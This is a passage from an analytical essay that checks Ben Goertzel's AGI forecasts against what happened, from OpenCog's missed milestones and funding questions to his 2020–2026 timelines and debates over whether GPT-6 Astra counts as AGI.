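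The stage for 2015 and 2016 consisted largely of first experiments in areas such as theorem proving and laboratory control, and of abilities with no clear standard for success, like flexible language learning. The developers may have done some of this, but it's impossible to say what would have completed the stage. The targets for 2017 and 2018 were much clearer, but OpenCog produced none of them. One was an artificial scientist that would run a small molecular biology laboratory on its own, from designing the experiments to describing the results in English. The others were a household robot that would take spoken or written instructions and share what it learned with other robots, and a virtual assistant that would accompany its employer online.

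Between 2019 and 2021 the developers would combine these specialists into one mind with "full-on" human-level AGI and teach it enough computer science to improve parts of its own program. From 2021 to 2023 it would learn to improve itself more deeply, at first in closed test environments. This is close to the machine that Loosemore and Goertzel require for an explosion. Their essay gives no date for that machine, but Goertzel's own project did, and the date has passed.

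V2 was a less demanding target than human-level AGI. Goertzel had said in 2010 that he wanted such a demonstration because investors who asked a local university's AI expert would hear that AGI was centuries away, and a 900-page book on his design wouldn't change their minds. He hoped an "AGI Sputnik" would make the world take AGI seriously, as the first satellite had done for space flight, and bring in money for OpenCog and many other projects. He first expected V2 by 2020, then by 2025, but no OpenCog system had such an effect by either date.

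Something like the Sputnik moment did happen when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Goertzel was right that a striking demonstration would attract heavy investment. But the demonstration came from a large neural network, and most of the money went to other companies' neural networks, so his forecast about his own system failed.

### Was money the problem?

In 2020 Goertzel attributed the missed dates to a lack of funding. When OpenCog was new, he had written that, as far as he could recall, he had always assumed adequate funding when making such projections. The bankruptcy notice and the roadmap are exceptions, but he was indeed short of money for most of these years. In 2010 he expected to be able to pay only a handful of people to work on OpenCog full time.

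In *What would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel had also estimated the staff and money he needed. He listed ten AI programmers, five infrastructure programmers, five people for robotics, five for the virtual world, and a few testers and managers. At an average of $130,000 each, these 33 people would cost about $4.3 million a year. Hardware and an office brought the total to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. The work might take three years or as many as eight. It might cost $10 million to $13 million in a cheaper country and $35 million in Silicon Valley.

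The $25 million would have paid only for the toddler, not for human-level AGI. Goertzel thought the step from there to a Nobel-winning scientist might not take much longer, but he didn't include it in the budget. In the undated *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc*, he estimates that a few million dollars would pay for an early robot toddler in three to five years, and that hundreds of millions might produce an AGI at the level of a human adult in the same time, if someone ran the project very well.

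In December 2017 Goertzel's new company, SingularityNET, sold $36 million of its digital tokens in under a minute, FinSMEs (2017) reported. That was more than his 2010 estimate of $25 million for building a toddler-level AI, which was about $28 million in 2017 dollars. SingularityNET also reported demand for $361 million of tokens, ten times what it sold, and capped what each person could buy.

Goertzel replies that the money was for a platform. This is a reasonable defence of how he spent it, because the company had promised its buyers a marketplace and could hardly have spent everything on OpenCog. Demand for tokens during a cryptocurrency boom also does not show that anyone would have paid $361 million for AGI research.

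But at the time, Goertzel wrote in a post on his website, *SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". The two statements are compatible if he saw the platform as a route to AGI, but then he had a large sum to spend on AGI and chose to spend it on a marketplace, which is different from having no money. He could still say that $36 million was too little for human-level AGI, and by the costs given in his FAQ he would be right. A lack of funding therefore plausibly explains why he had not built an adult-level system, but it does not explain well why he had not built a toddler-level one after 2017.

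Webmind is a better test because it had money. At its peak it had about 130 employees, and some 50 scientists and engineers worked on its AI, more than the 33 people Goertzel asked for in 2010. They had about three years. He wished afterwards for five years of secure funding, and in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* he regretted that the company hadn't been better prepared for bad luck. But he also wrote there that "there wasn't really any way to speed up" the work on the thinking machine, because his team had to go down many dead ends to learn what would work. If he was right, more money would have let the research continue longer but might not have made it much faster.

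Progress on the two projects supports the same conclusion. In 2001 Goertzel considered the Webmind engine three-quarters finished. In 2010 he estimated that his developers had written perhaps 40% of OpenCog's AGI design, which he called "the same design I've been refining since about 1996". The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, since he had changed the design a great deal, and Novamente had chosen which parts to build partly for their use to paying customers. Still, the finished share fell over nine years, probably because he had learned that the task was bigger than he thought. Extra money can pay for a larger task only if the estimate of its size is roughly right, and Goertzel's estimates kept proving too small.

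This history shows that the projects lacked more than funding. It doesn't show that the design could never have worked, because Webmind failed before anyone could teach its engine properly, and OpenCog never had the team of 33.

### Conditions that are never met

A forecast of the form "if P, then Q" is wrong only if P happens and Q does not. If Goertzel forecasts AGI within ten years of adequate funding, and the funding never comes, his forecast can't be proved right or wrong. Until the funding comes, he would have the same record as someone who forecast AGI two years after funding, or fifty. So "condition not met" has to be a separate score, and a long series of such scores is very little evidence of whether a forecaster is any good.

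Goertzel once said he would still think OpenCog roughly as worthwhile if his time estimate, then three to ten years, was wrong by a factor of five, but that a factor of ten would give him pause. This was a good test to set himself, but if only adequately funded years count, it has hardly begun and may never end.

The harm is smaller when the condition is precise. Anyone with $25 million could have tested the 2010 estimate by funding the work, but "if we really tried" could mean almost anything. Goertzel was also asking for money when he made that estimate, as he was in the 2001 essay. A researcher looking for investors has a reason to make the goal sound close and cheap, even if he is sincere. In the 2010 post, Goertzel said he had examined himself for wishful thinking and concluded that he was not deluding himself, though he admitted that timing is hard to estimate for any software project.

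Forecasters can avoid the problem by also giving a date for the case where the condition isn't met. Goertzel does this in the FAQ, where he expects human-level AGI between 2020 and 2035 even without a massive infusion of funding. That forecast covers AGI built by anyone, so if it turns out wrong, he can't blame a lack of money for OpenCog.

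## Forecasts about the whole field, 2020 to 2026

The FAQ's window of 2020 to 2035 is the widest Goertzel has given for AGI from any developer. Since 2020 he has made about ten more such forecasts, most with nearer dates. They don't depend on funding for OpenCog, so they are a fairer test of his judgement of the field than his forecasts about his own systems.

### The dates

In 2020 Goertzel expected AGI "in the next decade". In 2023 he gave a talk called "AGI is 5 Years Away!" at MindFest, a conference listed on the website of Florida Atlantic University's *Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society*. That year he also began to forecast AGI in three to eight years, and he repeated that range in March 2024 at the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City. There he thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super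 intelligence'*.

By 2024, Goertzel had narrowed the range to "three to five years", according to TechRadar's interview *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*, which can be dated by its invitation to apply for grants before 1 December of that year. In May 2025, he gave one to three years at a cryptocurrency conference in Toronto, according to Cointelegraph's *‘In ‘93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized’*. He also predicted AGI in two years in *Why We Will Reach AGI in Two Years..and It Will Be Decentralized*, a talk at Consensus Hong Kong, which is run by the same organiser. That conference met in February 2025 and February 2026, so the deadline is early 2027 or early 2028, depending on when he gave the talk.

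In January 2026, Goertzel wrote in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* that his best guess for AGI was 2027 or 2028, and that 2026 was possible but not probable. The next month he made a narrower claim, in BeInCrypto's *Crypto's AI Pivot*, that humans would remain better at strategic thinking for about two more years. His latest statement is in a podcast interview from later in the first half of 2026, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Shapira asked whether 2029 was still a good estimate, and Goertzel agreed but said it might be 2027 or 2032.

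| Occasion | Forecast | Window | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In the next decade | 2020–2030 | Open |
| MindFest, 2023 | Five years | Up to 2028 | Open |
| 2023 | Three to eight years | 2026–2031 | Open |
| Beneficial AGI Summit, 2024 | Three to eight years | 2027–2032 | Not yet open |
| TechRadar, 2024 | Three to five years | 2027–2029 | Not yet open |
| Toronto, 2025 | One to three years | 2026–2028 | Open |
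| Hong Kong, 2025 or 2026 | Two years | Up to 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| Article, January 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | 2027–2028 | Not yet open |
| Shapira interview, 2026 | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | 2027–2032 | Not yet open |

None of the forecast periods has ended, so Goertzel hasn't missed any of these forecasts yet. His estimate of the time remaining has fallen from ten years to about three, while the expected date has stayed between 2027 and 2030. This is an improvement on his earlier ten-year forecast, whose target date kept moving later.

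Goertzel based the date partly on the work of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted human-level AI by 2029. At the 2024 summit, Goertzel listed Kurzweil's modelling first among his reasons, ahead of the progress of language models and his own research.

Goertzel also told Shapira that humanity is now "really trying" to build AGI, and that it began trying only when ChatGPT appeared. His old forecast of "ten years, if we really tried" depended on that effort. By his account, then, nobody could test the forecast for its first sixteen years, but it can now be checked in late 2032, ten years after ChatGPT's release.

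Goertzel expects a human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months, and far superhuman one or two years later. He thinks the explosion could take as little as a week if the machine weren't cautious about altering itself. In the 2011 essay, an AGI that couldn't improve its software would fall back on faster hardware. Goertzel now expects software improvements to come first. The machine would rewrite its own code to use its existing hardware 10 to 100 times as efficiently, and better chips would follow. This avoids the wait for new chip factories, but the forecast now depends on how many computing experiments the rewriting needs.

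### Does AGI already exist?

Several of the open forecasts would be correct if AGI had already arrived, and some people in the industry think it has. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covers the launch of the model that prompted the claim. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived.

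A few days later, the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with the many tests researchers have proposed and notes that none is generally accepted. The answer therefore depends on which definition is used.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a fairly low bar for "minimal AGI" and a high one for "full AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and full AGI as covering the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies.

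Astra has a reasonable claim to have met the lower bar. One piece of evidence is its performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions. A system must explore them, work out how they behave, choose goals and plan, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, is confident that people will find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

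The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much stricter definition of AGI for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks specialists about the future of AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on the market that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

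Astra almost certainly falls short of that. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line. Neither score is a direct comparison with professionals, but a system that fails more than a quarter of OSWorld 2.0 is unlikely to beat nine out of ten professionals in every office job.

Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years* recorded another definition of AGI, Goertzel's own, in early 2024: "the general intelligence of a really smart human on their best day". Goertzel also requires a machine to generalise well beyond its training. Economic usefulness isn't enough for him, because most paid work repeats what somebody has done before. He thought language models might make 80% to 95% of jobs obsolete without being AGI, and admitted that he hadn't foreseen this. A model could therefore meet the definition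 in OpenAI's charter, which is based on how well it performs most economically valuable work, and still fail Goertzel's.

Whether his forecasts were right depends on the definition of AGI. If Astra counts, his forecasts from 2020, MindFest and Toronto were correct, as was the first "three to eight years", but the windows he gave in 2024 and his best guess of January 2026 would be too late. By his own definition or LEAP's, all of these forecasts are undecided.

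Goertzel's own definition is the fairest one to use, since it is what he meant, but nobody can measure a really smart human's best day. Other researchers have tried to be more precise. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses psychometrics, the science of testing mental abilities, to divide intelligence into broad abilities that can be tested separately. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Unless Goertzel adopts a test like these before his forecast periods end, he and his critics could look at the same machine in 2029 and disagree about whether his forecast came true.

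### The route to AGI

Goertzel could be right about when AGI will arrive even if he is wrong about which methods will produce it. In 2020 he argued that scaling up existing methods would never achieve AGI on its own and that its returns would diminish within a decade. He also thought that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year, was not on the path to AGI.

The deadline for the claim about returns is 2030, but the evidence so far is against it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Overall progress has kept to the faster trend that began in 2024. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, wrote that many would agree scaling had reached the point of diminishing returns.

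Fast progress doesn't refute the claim that scaling alone would fail, because the companies haven't relied on scaling alone. Todd attributes the gains to training on more data, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), more computing time for each answer, and software that lets a model work as an agent. Goertzel made the same point when he told Shapira that the leaked code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained about 600,000 lines of "neural-symbolic hackery" in addition to the language model.

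Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 give Goertzel some support, since changing the software around the model raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%. But that software only preserved the model's own reasoning, without adding the different kind of reasoning that Goertzel thought AGI would need.

His remark about GPT-3 has held up worst. OpenAI used the same approach for its later models, including the one behind ChatGPT, and people now argue that these might be AGI. Goertzel has since softened his view. In 2024 he told Koetsier that transformers, the neural networks behind language models, might make up 20% of an AGI, "not 90% but also not 1%". He said they could supply information, help to teach a young AGI and help it decide what to pay attention to. In 2026 he described language models as "an amazing knowledge oracle" that could plug into an AGI's main cognitive loop without being its centre.

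The reply is sensible, but it weakens the original claim considerably, because it is hard to call a component of the final system off the path. The reply is also hard to test, since there is no agreed way to measure a fifth of an architecture. A clearer test would be whether a large neural network controls the first AGI's main loop.

Goertzel's best reason for expecting something else is that a brain goes on learning as it works, while companies freeze a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, after training. A neural network that keeps learning tends to lose old knowledge as it gains new knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Goertzel regards the external memory that companies attach to their models as a workaround.

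His complaint about creativity is now much weaker. He told Shapira that language models recombine their training material "in a shallow way". In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify the proof. The proof may well recombine known techniques, as most proofs do, but if it did so in a shallow way, mathematicians would have found it long ago.

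Goertzel's preferred alternative is OpenCog Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog. It combines neural networks with logical reasoning, for arguments with many steps, and evolutionary learning, which creates new things by varying and combining old ones. Much of the work has been preparation. In UX Magazine's *Decentralized AI Is the Future*, Goertzel describes his team as emerging from a couple of years of building tools. In January 2026 he named Hyperon as one of several approaches that might produce the breakthrough, and he later told Shapira that he expected to reach AGI before the large companies and the Chinese government. But when the AGI Society had a claim of AGI to examine in September, the system was OpenAI's. If a company like OpenAI reaches AGI by 2029 with a large neural network at the centre, Goertzel will have predicted the date correctly but not the method.

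### Other forecasters

Goertzel's dates were early even among enthusiasts. In the 2009 conference survey, he and two colleagues asked 21 people when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, matching the abilities of a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science and achieving superhuman intelligence. They also asked how much difference a large increase in funding would make. Most respondents expected human-level AI by mid-century.

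In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about AI and found that many placed its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. A forecast of that length can excite people without soon being proved wrong. Goertzel has usually predicted ten years or less, which means he risks being proved wrong sooner, but the record of his own projects gives no reason to think his forecasts are more accurate.

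Legg, who once worked for Goertzel, has been more consistent. He has long expected AGI around 2028, and according to The Decoder he gives even odds of minimal AGI by then. He expects full AGI three to six years later, or roughly 2031 to 2034. Goertzel's "really smart human" is closer to full AGI, so the two disagree by only a few years. Legg's forecasts are easier to judge because he attaches a probability. Goertzel's "three to eight years" could mean that he is 50% sure or 95% sure, and a miss would count much more heavily against him if he were 95% sure.

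Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in August in *'It's Soon'*. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus are more cautious. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, and that their median forecast had fallen from 50 years away.

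LEAP's experts are much further from Goertzel's forecast. In April and May 2026, they gave a median date of 2050 and a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, but both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying by 80% to remove the assumption gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and even odds by roughly 2057. The chance of AGI by 2029 must therefore be well below 20%. LEAP's demanding definition of AGI and its rule that most of the panel must agree that AGI exists explain part of the gap.

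LEAP's experts may also be underestimating the pace of AI progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, because what they expected in six months took six to eighteen.

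This is a good reason to doubt the 2050 date, but a weaker reason to believe the 2029 one. Most of the forecasts that proved too slow were about benchmarks and revenue, but LEAP defines AGI in terms of jobs, and most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Forecasts about mathematics can be compared with a known result. In January 2026 Goertzel expected AI to contribute to longstanding unsolved problems that year, "possibly including progress on" the Millennium Prize problems. Others had been far more cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median estimate of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027, and more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054.

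This is Goertzel's most clearly successful forecast, although he made it only months ahead, when AI had already mastered the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also hedged the most striking part with "possibly". He had expected logic-based systems to supply the long chains of reasoning that original science needs, but a language model company's internal system found the Navier–Stokes proof, and formal logic was used only to check it.
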